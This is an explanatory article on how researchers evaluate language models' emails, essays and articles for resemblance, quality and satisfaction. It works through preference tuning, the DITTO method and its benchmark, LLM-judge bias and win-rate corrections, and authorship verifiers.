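# Evaluating preference-tuned language models on emails, essays and articles

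## What does it mean to evaluate a model's emails, essays and articles?

Evaluating a language model's writing means scoring the emails, essays, articles and similar texts it produces. An email has no correct answer or test to check it against, as a maths problem or programming task usually does, so evaluators compare the model's text with writing by another model or a particular person. Most of the models evaluated are preference-tuned, meaning that developers have trained them further on judgements of which of two answers is better.

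For *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to write emails that a model could learn from. One task was to email a friend about a recent film or television show. GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, supplied a draft that opens with good wishes and recommends *Inception* in tidy paragraphs, calling the storyline "unique and complex", the effects "absolutely stunning" and Leonardo DiCaprio "fantastic in his role, as always". The participant could have edited this draft but instead wrote a new email with the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" It has no greeting, and most of it is an attempt to explain the film, in which people move backwards through time and which the writer still doesn't understand after watching it three times.

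The task has no single correct email. Even the word "recent", which looks like the one checkable part of the task, is ambiguous. *Inception* came out in 2010, so GPT-4's draft passes if "recent" means recently watched and fails if it means newly released. Which email is better also depends on the reader. The participant's email begins by mentioning that the friend already likes *Inception*, so GPT-4's recommendation would have been useless to that friend, but this information wasn't available to GPT-4. For a new colleague, GPT-4's tidy draft might be safer to send.

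People also depart from the model's draft in different ways. One participant wanted slang. Another had to ask a faculty member for guidance on a research mentorship application, and GPT-4 wrote five paragraphs of polite generalities. That participant kept the subject line and the formal tone, but shortened the email and asked which of several named professors were taking students that summer.

### Three targets

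The person whose own writing is the standard for a task is the demonstrator. The *Tenet* email is a demonstration when a model learns from it, and a reference text when an evaluator scores a model's output against it. With those terms in place, a score for a piece of writing can be aimed at any of three targets:

- **Resemblance:** does the text read like the work of a given author?
- **Quality:** do skilled readers think it good?
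- **Satisfaction:** does the person who asked for it prefer it?

The *Inception* draft does badly on resemblance, since almost nothing in it sounds like the participant. On quality it would probably get a middling mark. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of paired texts that trained readers marked from 0 to 3. A 2 means the writing is complete and well structured but predictable, which fits the draft closely. The *Tenet* email is harder to mark, because a reader who values voice might give it a 3 and one who minds run-on sentences might give it a 1. On satisfaction, the participant's rewrite shows that the *Inception* draft did not give them what they wanted, although someone who wanted a short, inoffensive note could have filled in two names and sent it.

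A text can also resemble a participant's writing without satisfying the participant. Suppose a model learned the *Tenet* manner perfectly and used it in a letter to the participant's academic supervisor. An evaluator measuring resemblance would record a success, but the participant would not send the letter. People often turn to a model because they do not want a text to read the way they would have written it.

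### How much model use is writing?

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to modify text the user supplies, by editing, critiquing, translating or summarising it. If an edit were scored on its resemblance to the user's text, a model could get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged.

Ying and colleagues say writing makes up over 40% of language model interactions, citing OpenAI's usage study and Anthropic's Economic Index. In the OpenAI study, however, 40% is writing's share of *work-related* messages in mid-2025. Those messages were only 27% of the total that June, so writing for work was roughly 11% of all messages. Writing of all kinds made up 24% of messages, down from 36% a year earlier. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and excluded business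 plans. Its "writing" category is also broader than the creative fiction, persuasive essays and personal expression that Ying and colleagues have in mind, and fiction was the least frequent of its five kinds of writing.

Anthropic's more recent Economic Index report (June 2026) sorts conversations by what the user takes away from them. Written deliverables, which include presentations as well as documents, accounted for about a third of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Documents and reports alone were 15% of all conversations, and email drafts were 7% of the conversations about work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the three leading uses of individual ChatGPT accounts. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, writing comes up more often in work than outside it.

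Writing's share of use also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, writing remains the most common use of ChatGPT among business customers, while coding and system operations make up nearly 75% of messages to agents, the tools that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. So a quarter to a third of chat use is a fair estimate for general-purpose assistants, and 40% is too high.

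### How preference tuning works

GPT-4's draft reads the way it does partly because of how developers train such models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from good example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person reads both and picks one. After many such choices, the developers have a large set of triples, each containing a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

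The next step turns choices into numbers. It assumes that every text has some hidden reward r for a given prompt, and that the chance of one text beating another depends on the gap between their rewards. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1, and A should win about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

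Nobody observes r directly, so the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a text and returns a single number. Training adjusts this network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below.

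Finally, the developer trains the language model itself with reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant called β, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, which serves as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on texts like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a single high-reward answer.

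Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation begins from a known result. For any reward r, the best language model under the β penalty gives each text a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(r / β)

Rafailov and colleagues turned this around. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also implies a reward: β times the log of how much more likely the model makes a text than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term would be very expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two texts written for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is

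P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made A 20 times as likely as it was and B half as likely. The implied gap is 0.37, and the implied chance that A wins is 59%. The developer can now train the language model directly on the human choices, raising the probability of winners and lowering that of losers, with the largest adjustments where the implied rewards have a pair in the wrong order.

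### Why the result can sound generic

In both versions of the procedure, the reward depends on the prompt and the text but not on who made the choice, which matters a great deal for emails. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and Shaikh and colleagues argue that the result is a "collective voice of many" that suits no one in particular.

In an invented example of how this could happen, 100 readers compare three styles of email: slangy, terse and tidy. Forty readers like slangy best and terse least, and another 40 have the reverse order. The remaining 20 like tidy best and split evenly between the other two. Tidy beats each of the other styles by 60 votes to 40, a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.41, even though 80 of the 100 readers prefer another style.

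Optimisation then enlarges that 60–40 lead. Suppose a reference model writes the three styles equally often and β is 0.1, the highest value that Shaikh and colleagues tried in their own training. By the formula for the best model, tidy becomes about 58 times as likely as either rival and takes up 97% of the output. Real training may not reach this optimum, and real readers disagree about more than tone, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

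The evidence that this happened to GPT-4 is suggestive. Shaikh and colleagues compared the words in its emails with those in emails from models they had trained on individual participants' demonstrations. GPT-4 overused stock courtesies such as "hope this message finds you well", and it wrote about "trust" and "initiative" in emails to close collaborators. The comparison establishes that GPT-4 has a house style. They suspect that preference tuning produced it, but they could not check this without GPT-4's training data.

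### Instruments: overlap scores, people and LLM judges

Word-overlap scores are the most mechanical of the three common methods. They measure how much of a reference text reappears in the model's output. ROUGE, designed for summaries, counts shared words or short sequences of words. METEOR, designed for translation, also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, and lowers the score when the matches come in a scattered order. Both make sense for tasks where good answers share much of their wording.

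When emails are scored by their word overlap with a reference text, the score can miss differences in subject and voice. Suppose the reference is the participant's "the special effects are so dope" and the output is GPT-4's "The visuals and special effects were absolutely stunning". The output has the same subject as the reference and contains three of its six words, so its single-word ROUGE score, measured as the share of reference words recovered, is 50%. The two-word score is 20%, because only "special effects" recurs out of five two-word sequences. An output of "the garlic bread is so dope" would also get a single-word score of 50%, though it shares the participant's voice and not the subject. Ying and colleagues dismiss such metrics for open-ended writing in a single sentence, and this example suggests why few people now dispute that view.

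Human comparison can measure satisfaction or quality, depending on who judges the texts. Shaikh and colleagues had participants choose between outputs for tasks they had specified themselves, without knowing which system wrote which. Each participant made 20 choices, and these measure satisfaction. Ying and colleagues hired 11 readers who had passed a test in critiquing creative texts and then completed eight hours of training on a shared set of criteria. These readers had no personal use for the texts, so their marks measure quality.

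An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score a text or to choose between two. It is cheap enough to run thousands of times, but evaluators need separate evidence of how often its verdicts match those of human readers. The prompt determines what the judge measures. Shaikh and colleagues showed GPT-4 a sample of an author's writing and two candidate texts, and asked it to judge by similarity which candidate that author wrote. Ying and colleagues asked their judges to select the preferred text for its creativity, style and emotional resonance. Both studies used LLM judges, but a high score from one prompt is very weak evidence about the score from the other.

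### Pairwise choice and absolute scores

A judge of either sort can choose between two texts or score each one. Choosing is easier, because the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 2 means and apply it consistently across hundreds of emails. Evaluators usually report the choices as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges choose a system's text. But a win rate depends on the other systems in the comparison. A system that wins 75% of the time may be good, or its rivals may be poor. One of two emails will also win even if neither is fit to send.

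Absolute scoring can show that both texts are bad, and it allows comparison between texts that were never judged side by side. It also needs much more preparation, judging by the eight hours of training. Ying and colleagues used both methods, collecting scores from 0 to 3 and then converting them into pairs. They included a pair in their test set only if at least two of three readers agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the choice of winner more trustworthy but removes the close pairs, which readers disagree about most.

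A reward model's scores are relative, because only the differences between scores for texts for the same prompt affect its training. A reward of 2.0 for one person's email and 1.2 for another person's essay therefore does not mean that the email is better.

In pairwise judging, a judge may also favor whichever text comes first. If an LLM judge always picks the first text and the evaluator always puts the new system's email first, the new system wins 100% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the verdicts. With the biased judge, this would give the new system a 50% win rate. The average alone can still mislead, because a discerning judge comparing two evenly matched systems would also give a 50% win rate. Counting how often swapping the order changes which text the judge prefers helps distinguish the two cases.

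Swapping the order of the texts doesn't correct for a preference for length, since the longer text is longer in either position. Ying and colleagues tried to address this by rejecting pairs with large differences in length. Even so, the lengths of the winning English texts in their set vary about three times as widely as those of the losing ones.

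## How do you test whether a model writes like a particular person?

Resemblance is the easiest of the three targets to test because who wrote an email is a matter of fact, while readers can disagree about whether it is good. An evaluator can set aside some of a person's texts and check that a judge can tell them apart from other people's before using the judge to assess a model's output. Shaikh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 20 authors, then tested similar models with 16 people who had supplied their own emails.

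They trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a small open-weight model from 2023, and used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. The win rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do with seven of someone's emails. The design of the test is much less dated, and its results can still be misleading for much the same reasons.

### Training on seven texts

DPO needs pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. A person with seven emails to offer has no such pairs, and won't want to spend a week marking model outputs to produce them. The method that Shaikh and colleagues propose, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), manufactures the pairs from the seven emails:

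1. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations in the ordinary way, by making the author's words more probable. This step alone is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.
2. The model writes several outputs for each of the author's prompts.
3. Every output becomes the loser in a pair, with the author's own text for that prompt as the winner. Outputs from later rounds also count as winners over outputs from earlier rounds.
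4. DPO trains the model on a mixture of these pairs, and the process returns to step 2.

In the mixture, 70% of the pairs compare the author's text with one of the model's current outputs, 20% compare it with an output from an earlier round, and 10% compare a later output with an earlier one. With seven texts and ten outputs per prompt, one round yields 70 pairs of author against model. Four rounds yield 280 of those, plus 4,200 possible pairs of a later output against an earlier one for the same prompt.

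No human reads these pairs, so the method depends on its two assumptions about which text is better. The first, that the author's writing beats the model's, is true almost by definition if the goal is to sound like the author. It is less safe if the goal is good writing, because some of the model's outputs may be better than a hurried email. Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of training can make a model better than its demonstrator. The second assumption, that the model improves with every round, isn't guaranteed. It mostly held, although the win rate dipped slightly in the second round and fell again when training went beyond six rounds.

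Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. On the student texts described below, the full method had a win rate of 70.1%. Leaving out the pairs that compare later outputs with earlier ones lowered this by only 2 points, and leaving out the pairs that compare the author's texts with outputs from earlier rounds lowered it by 6.5. Generating all the outputs at the start, instead of new ones in each round, lowered the win rate to 57.3%. The largest drop, to 45.8%, came from updating the reference model every round, probably because this lets the model overfit when there are so few texts.

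The method has drawbacks that a test of resemblance doesn't measure. Training on seven texts took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for SFT. A model trained on one student's writing solved 13% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, while the original model solved 31%. Shaikh and colleagues avoided that loss by using the original model to select which requests to pass to the specialised version.

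### Two old collections of texts

The 20 authors come from two collections that researchers had already used for authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a document. Ten are from CMCC, which contains student writing, and ten are from CCAT, which contains news articles. Each author contributed seven texts for training and two or three each for validation and testing. Both collections differ somewhat from what the DITTO paper's description suggests.

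CMCC dates from 2006 and 2007. Sabin, Goodwin and colleagues paid college students to give their opinions on six topics in six genres (*Gender Differences across Correlated Corpora*, 2008). The topics were the Catholic Church, gay marriage, the Iraq war, marijuana legalisation, privacy and gender discrimination. The genres were email, essay, phone interview, blog, online chat and group discussion. In the final collection, 21 students each have a complete set of 36 texts (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, 2009).

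The students' emails are a poor sample of the emails people ask models to write. Each student went to a small campus lab, logged in to a mail server that worked only there, and answered six messages from a research assistant asking for an opinion. No student was trying to get a colleague to do something or wondering how a friend would take a joke. For the blogs, students wrote under screen names in groups of four, and a research assistant introduced the next topic once everyone had written at least 300 words. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the data are "somewhat homogeneous", and defend this as a way to remove other influences on style. That trade-off is sensible for a study of what makes individuals recognisable.

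It is also unclear which genres the DITTO benchmark includes. Shaikh and colleagues write that they kept only emails and blog posts, but the CMCC prompt they print as an example asks for an essay of about 500 words on Denver's decision to legalise small amounts of marijuana. Sabin and colleagues set that length for the essays, and Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues list that question for the marijuana topic. Shaikh and colleagues used 12 texts per student, but any two genres with six topics each would give that number, so it doesn't show which genres they kept. It would be safer to describe the CMCC result as being about students' opinion pieces than about email.

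Shaikh and colleagues describe CCAT incorrectly. In their appendix, they attribute the articles to the French service of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, though they also cite the correct source, a Reuters archive called RCV1. That archive holds over 800,000 English-language stories that Reuters journalists produced between August 1996 and August 1997 (Lewis, Yang and colleagues, 2004, *RCV1*). CCAT is the code that Reuters put on stories about companies and industry. Shaikh and colleagues sometimes call their set CCAT50, which suggests a well-known subset with 50 authors. Liu (2006), in *Reuter_50_50*, describes that subset as 100 stories from each of the 50 authors with the most text among those who wrote CCAT stories. The subset keeps to one broad subject to try to stop a program from identifying reporters by what they cover.

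The mistake doesn't change the win rates, but it does affect how to interpret them. The ten CCAT authors all wrote about business for Reuters in the same year, and presumably shared a house style that editors enforced. A model can therefore match much of any one author's style by learning the agency's.

### What the judge compares

GPT-4 compared outputs from two systems and picked the one closer to a text by the author, judging each pair in both orders. The models had not trained on that text, because otherwise a model could win by repeating phrases it had memorised.

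The task looks easy in the examples that Shaikh and colleagues print, where most readers would pick DITTO's essay over GPT-4's as closer to the student's. The student's essay on Denver contains the phrase "one huge, bone-crushingly important, monumental difference". DITTO's is flatter but similarly direct, with short sentences and an impatient "Fine, add a proviso". GPT-4 had the student's seven training texts in its prompt but still wrote about "the myriad of implications this policy shift has".

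But these essays differ in opinion as well as in voice. The student approves of Denver's decision, and DITTO's essay includes the sentence "I absolutely support this decision". The opening of GPT-4's essay is neutral, describing the decision only as worth thoughtful examination. A judge looking for similarity could choose DITTO's essay for its opinion alone.

The way the texts were divided makes this more likely. If each student's 12 texts cover six topics in two genres, then every test text has a partner by the same student on the same topic. Seven of the other 11 texts went into training, so with a random split the partner is among them 64% of the time. A model trained on a student's blog post about marijuana can predict fairly well what the student will argue in an essay on marijuana. Reproducing someone's opinions is part of writing like them, but it is a different ability from learning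 their style and applying it to a new subject, which is what a person who wants help with a new email needs.

The news articles have a different problem. Each prompt gives only the opening sentence of a real story and asks for the rest, so the models can hardly get the facts right. One prompt is about two troubled Japanese banks, the first about to merge and the second to restructure. The real story names them as Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Nippon Credit Bank. GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, names Sumitomo Trust and Tokai Bank. The SFT model's article reports the liquidation of a property company, and DITTO's has a made-up quotation from "Finance Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto", who was prime minister at the time. All three articles are worthless as journalism, but a judge can still sensibly rank them by how much they sound like the reporter.

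### The results, and what a win rate is relative to

Shaikh and colleagues compared seven systems for each author. Three were DITTO, SFT and SPIN, an earlier method that, like DITTO, trains a model to prefer human texts to its own outputs, but was designed for thousands of examples. The other four were Mistral and GPT-4, each with the author's training texts in the prompt (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot). DITTO won 71.67% of its comparisons on CMCC and 82.50% on CCAT. The table gives the rounded average over both collections, calculated from the reported leads.

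| System | What it had from the author | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral) | Seven texts, plus the pairs built from them | 77% |
| SFT (Mistral) | Seven texts for training | 65% |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | Seven texts in the prompt | 59% |
| SPIN (Mistral) | Seven texts for training | 57% |
| Few-shot Mistral | Seven texts in the prompt | 44% |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | Nothing | 26% |
| Zero-shot Mistral | Nothing | 23% |

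As you might expect, systems trained on the author's texts mostly beat those given the texts only in the prompt, and both beat systems given no information about the author. A 7-billion-parameter model with 15 minutes of training even beat GPT-4, which was far more capable at almost everything else.

DITTO's lead was much more consistent on the news articles (CCAT) than on the student texts (CMCC). On CCAT, it had the highest win rate for nine of the ten reporters. The other Mistral systems averaged 73.89% for SFT, 62.13% for SPIN, 40.37% for few-shot prompting and 18.06% for zero-shot. On CMCC, where SFT averaged 56.78%, DITTO came first for only five of the ten students, and few-shot prompting came first for three.

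The percentages are harder to interpret than the order. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate across a complete tournament is always 50%. The seven systems' average win rates in each collection therefore add up to 350%, even if all seven are poor imitators.

The choice of opponents can therefore change a win rate substantially. Suppose that on CCAT, DITTO beat the two zero-shot systems 98% of the time, which is plausible given how badly they did. It would then need to win only about 75% of its comparisons with the other four systems to average 82.5% over all six. Removing the two zero-shot systems would lower DITTO's score by more than 7 points, even though its output would be the same. For the same reason, DITTO's higher score on CCAT doesn't show that it imitated reporters better than it imitated students, because its opponents may have been worse at imitating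 reporters.

The author's own writing is not among the seven competitors either. GPT-4 was choosing between two machine texts, and had to pick one even if neither sounded much like the author, so 77% is not the share of cases in which it took DITTO's text for the author's.

The win rates also don't show whether a model has learned an author's own style or just the style of the author's group. This is a serious gap on CCAT, where an SFT or DITTO model that had learned only generic Reuters prose would beat zero-shot GPT-4 for every reporter. A better test would compare the outputs of models trained on two different reporters, using one reporter's text as the reference. If the judge picked that reporter's model about half the time, the training would have taught only house style.

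Shaikh and colleagues suspected that prompted models sound generic because the style developers trained into them is too strong for a few examples to shift. To test this, they tried the base version of Mistral, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions and so should have no assistant style to unlearn. It did worse. In direct comparisons with DITTO, base Mistral won 9.4% of the time with few-shot prompting and 10.4% with SFT. (These win rates are easier to interpret than the ones in the table because they are against a single opponent.) Their explanation is that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to imitate a person. That seems right, but it also means this experiment can't confirm that the trained-in style was the obstacle.

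### How good is the judge?

This test depends on GPT-4 being able to recognise an author's writing. To check, Shaikh and colleagues gave it 950 pairs of human-written texts, each with one text by the target author and one by someone else. GPT-4 picked the target author's text 81.79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a respectable result for short texts by similar people. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the CMCC students' texts in five genres, then used it to attribute their emails. With the best set of word features, it identified all 21 students correctly. It had far more text to work with than GPT-4 did, since it was trained on thousands of words per student and given all six of a student's emails together. So the students do have recognisable habits, and a judge given one text at a time will miss some of them.

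The second check was for bias. LLM judges are known to favour text like their own, and Shaikh and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because the later Turbo versions favoured their own outputs more. They replaced the second human text in each pair with one that GPT-4 had written without examples. GPT-4 now identified the real author 98.8% of the time, which they take as evidence that the judge is "not overly biased towards its own outputs".

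It rules out a very large bias, because a judge that always preferred GPT-4's prose would have scored close to zero. But it is weak evidence about the benchmark's comparisons, where both texts are machine-written and often differ only slightly.

The Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section shows how much bias this check could miss. Suppose the judge gives GPT-4's prose an undeserved bonus of 1 point. The author's real text then needs an advantage of about 5.4 points for the judge to be right 98.8% of the time. Without the bonus, the judge would be right 99.6% of the time, so the bias lowers its accuracy in this check by less than 1 percentage point. But when a GPT-4 text and a Mistral text are equally close to the author's writing, the same bonus makes GPT-4 win 73% of the time instead of 50%.

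A bias of that kind would have helped the GPT-4 entries, so it can't explain why DITTO beat them, and if anything DITTO's true lead over GPT-4 was larger. The rankings in the middle of the table are less certain. Few-shot GPT-4 finished 2 points ahead of SPIN, for example, and even a small bias could account for that gap.

### Can the judge's errors be corrected?

If we know how often a judge is wrong, it seems possible to correct its overall results for those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Shaikh and colleagues did not apply such a correction, but their figures are enough to try it.

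Let p be the share of comparisons in which a system's text really is closer to the author's, w the win rate that the judge reports, and a the judge's accuracy. The judge reports a win when the system deserved it and the judge was right, or when the system didn't deserve it and the judge was wrong:

w = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Solving for p gives

p = (w − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

This version assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever system deserves to win. The general formula allows two different accuracies.

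With a at 0.8179, DITTO's win rate of 0.7167 on CMCC becomes 0.84. The corrected figure is higher because the judge's errors pull every score towards 50%. If DITTO should win 84 of 100 comparisons, the judge correctly gives it about 69 of those and wrongly gives it about 3 of the other 16, for a total of 72.

On CCAT the same calculation gives 1.01, which is impossible because a win rate can't exceed 100%. The judge is right 81.79% of the time, so even a system that deserved to win every comparison would have a reported win rate of only 81.79%, but DITTO's was 82.50%.

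An overshoot that small could be due to chance. If the 950 pairs are independent, the judge's accuracy is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, and at the top of that range, 84.2%, the corrected figure would be 0.98. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results for individual reporters. DITTO's win rate is above the ceiling for five of the ten, and the highest, 92.59%, corrects to 1.17. Three of the five would still be above the ceiling at 84.2% accuracy.

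So either the judge's accuracy in the benchmark was not 81.79%, or its errors did not fall equally on all systems, or both. There is good reason to expect the first, because the judge's accuracy depends on which texts it is comparing. GPT-4 scored 81.79% when telling apart two people of the same kind, such as two students with opinions about Iraq, and 98.8% when telling a person from zero-shot GPT-4. Comparing DITTO with a zero-shot model probably falls between these in difficulty, since one text has some of the author's habits and the other has none. Comparing DITTO with SFT may well be harder than all of these.

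This also casts doubt on the CMCC figure, even though 0.84 looks reasonable. If the judge's accuracy on those comparisons was 90%, the corrected win rate would be 0.77. The impossible CCAT value is useful mainly because it reveals an assumption that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this kind of correction can fail badly. The formula above divides by J, the sum of the judge's two accuracies minus 1, so any mistake in the assumed accuracy distorts the result more as the judge gets worse. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Here it equals 2a − 1, which is 0.64 for GPT-4 on human pairs.

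Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers, so the true result was available. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's, which is moderately informative. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could then put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that made the result look certain. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system and sharing a correction between systems only if their values are close.

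For exam answers, following this advice requires only some labelling. Imitations of an author are harder to evaluate. When a judge compares two texts by people, its choice is right or wrong because one of them is by the author. When both texts are by machines, neither is by the author, so no fact settles which is closer to the author's writing. An evaluator could ask people who know that writing, but they would sometimes disagree, and the resulting accuracy would only measure how often the judge agreed with them. The correction assumes that p has the same kind of true value as an exam mark. It doesn't for machine imitations, which is a reason to report the raw win rates with the validation figures and leave out the correction.

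### Asking the people whose emails they are

Besides using GPT-4, Shaikh and colleagues ran a test with the 16 people from the previous section. Each person specified four email tasks, some of them chosen from GPT-4's suggestions. They supplied two demonstrations for each of two tasks, giving the models four training texts per person. The other two tasks were for testing.

Five systems wrote emails for the test tasks: DITTO, SFT, and GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt, and a "self-prompt" that the participant wrote and refined. The self-prompt is the closest to what most people do when a draft comes out wrong. Each participant compared all ten pairs of systems blind on two test tasks, which gave 20 choices per participant and 320 in total.

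DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, few-shot GPT-4 51.6%, self-prompted GPT-4 46.9% and zero-shot GPT-4 27.3%. Each system took part in 128 of the 320 choices, so these percentages correspond to 88, 71, 66, 60 and 35 wins, which add up to 320. An earlier version of the paper ranks the systems in the same order but has different figures, including 72.1% for DITTO and 60.1% for SFT. The introduction of the published version still quotes leads based on those earlier figures.

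In the study, people made the choices instead of GPT-4, and DITTO again came first and zero-shot GPT-4 last. This answers the most obvious objection to the benchmark, that GPT-4's taste might have produced the result. The two sets of percentages can't be compared directly, because with five systems the averages add up to 250 and the mix of opponents is different. DITTO's 68.8% in the study therefore doesn't mean it performed worse than in the benchmark, where it averaged 77%.

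The criteria also differed, with GPT-4 choosing the text closer to the author's and the participants choosing the text they preferred. Both criteria produced the same winner, which suggests that, for these people and these emails, sounding more like the sender also made an email more welcome. The results could have differed, because a model can overdo an imitation. When the participant who wrote the *Tenet* email asked for one about a new recipe, few-shot GPT-4 wrote a clear but exaggerated imitation, with a "bomb-diggity recipe" that was "lip-smackingly DELISH". Shaikh and colleagues call this "cringe". DITTO's version was more restrained, and its best touch was an uncertain aside about how to spell "bolognese". It also opened with a hope that the friend was doing well, a courtesy that the participant had left out of the *Tenet* email.

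When self-prompting, participants could describe how they wanted the email to sound however they liked, and try again when it didn't work. The results were still slightly worse than those from GPT-4 given four of their emails, and far worse than DITTO's. People seem to find it easier to give examples of their writing than to describe it.

Participants also changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft on average, which is strong evidence that the drafts weren't what they wanted. The average normalised edit distance between the draft and the participant's final version was 0.43. Edit distance is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and normalising it puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A good part of the demonstrations may therefore still be GPT-4's wording. If a participant kept a bland opening paragraph because it was already there, the model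 learns to write bland openings and will seem to imitate the participant well when it does.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with the usual kind of preference data. One of them supplied four demonstrations and marked their preferences between 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. DPO on those 500 choices did not get close to DITTO on the four demonstrations, likely because neither output in a pair sounded like the person. Choices between outputs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped, but it would still have taken more than 500 to match DITTO. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, since they come from one author of the study, but the explanation is convincing because choosing can only select from what the model already writes.

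In the user study, the gap between DITTO and zero-shot GPT-4 is so wide that the sample size hardly matters, but the evidence that DITTO beats SFT is weaker. Each win rate would be uncertain by about 8 points in either direction even if all 128 choices were independent, and they are not, because 16 people made them and each person saw the same few emails several times. Only 32 choices compared DITTO directly with SFT. If the two systems were equally good, a split of 20–12 or wider in DITTO's favour would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The benchmark also puts DITTO ahead of SFT, so DITTO probably is better, but the user study alone would not establish this.

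The participants were also an unusual group. Shaikh and colleagues recruited them through Twitter, and the printed examples mention faculty members and research mentorships, which suggests that many were from universities. People who answer such a post are likely to know what these models sound like and to be tired of it. Someone who had never noticed GPT-4's style, or who worried about their own written English, might well have preferred its tidy draft. All the tasks were emails, most of them short enough to take in at a glance. An essay or article has to hold together over several pages, and a model that gets someone's tone right in the first paragraph may not sustain it for that long.

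## How far does the score depend on which of the author's texts is used?

To measure how closely a model's output resembles an author's writing, an evaluator has to choose which of the author's texts to compare it with. This could be a text the model learned from, one it was never given, or the author's own answer to the same prompt. The same output can score very differently depending on which text is used.

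In the DITTO benchmark, GPT-4 compared outputs with a text from outside the training set. Shaikh and colleagues write that GPT-4 chose the output that most closely matched "the validation or test text", and their wording suggests that this text was the author's answer to the same prompt. A little doubt remains because GPT-4's prompt labels the text "demo", their usual short form for a training demonstration.

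### How an authorship verifier works

Many evaluators use an authorship verifier instead of a general-purpose judge like GPT-4. Some verifiers process two texts together and estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote both. Others, called style embeddings, turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are.

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a common choice of the second kind. Its developers trained a neural network on millions of Reddit posts, adjusting it until posts by the same user produced similar lists and posts by different users produced dissimilar ones. To compare two emails, the evaluator treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

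similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The cosine similarity of two LUAR lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The individual numbers in a LUAR list have no agreed meaning, so a high similarity doesn't show whether the emails share punctuation, sentence length or subject.

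A similarity score also means little without typical scores to compare it with. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) measured these using posts by 50 bloggers. With five posts in each set, the average LUAR similarity was 0.756 between two sets by the same blogger and 0.626 between sets by different bloggers.

The usual measure of a verifier's reliability is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random pair of texts by one author scores higher than a random pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier gives 1. In Sawant's test, LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with one post on each side of the comparison and 0.96 with five.

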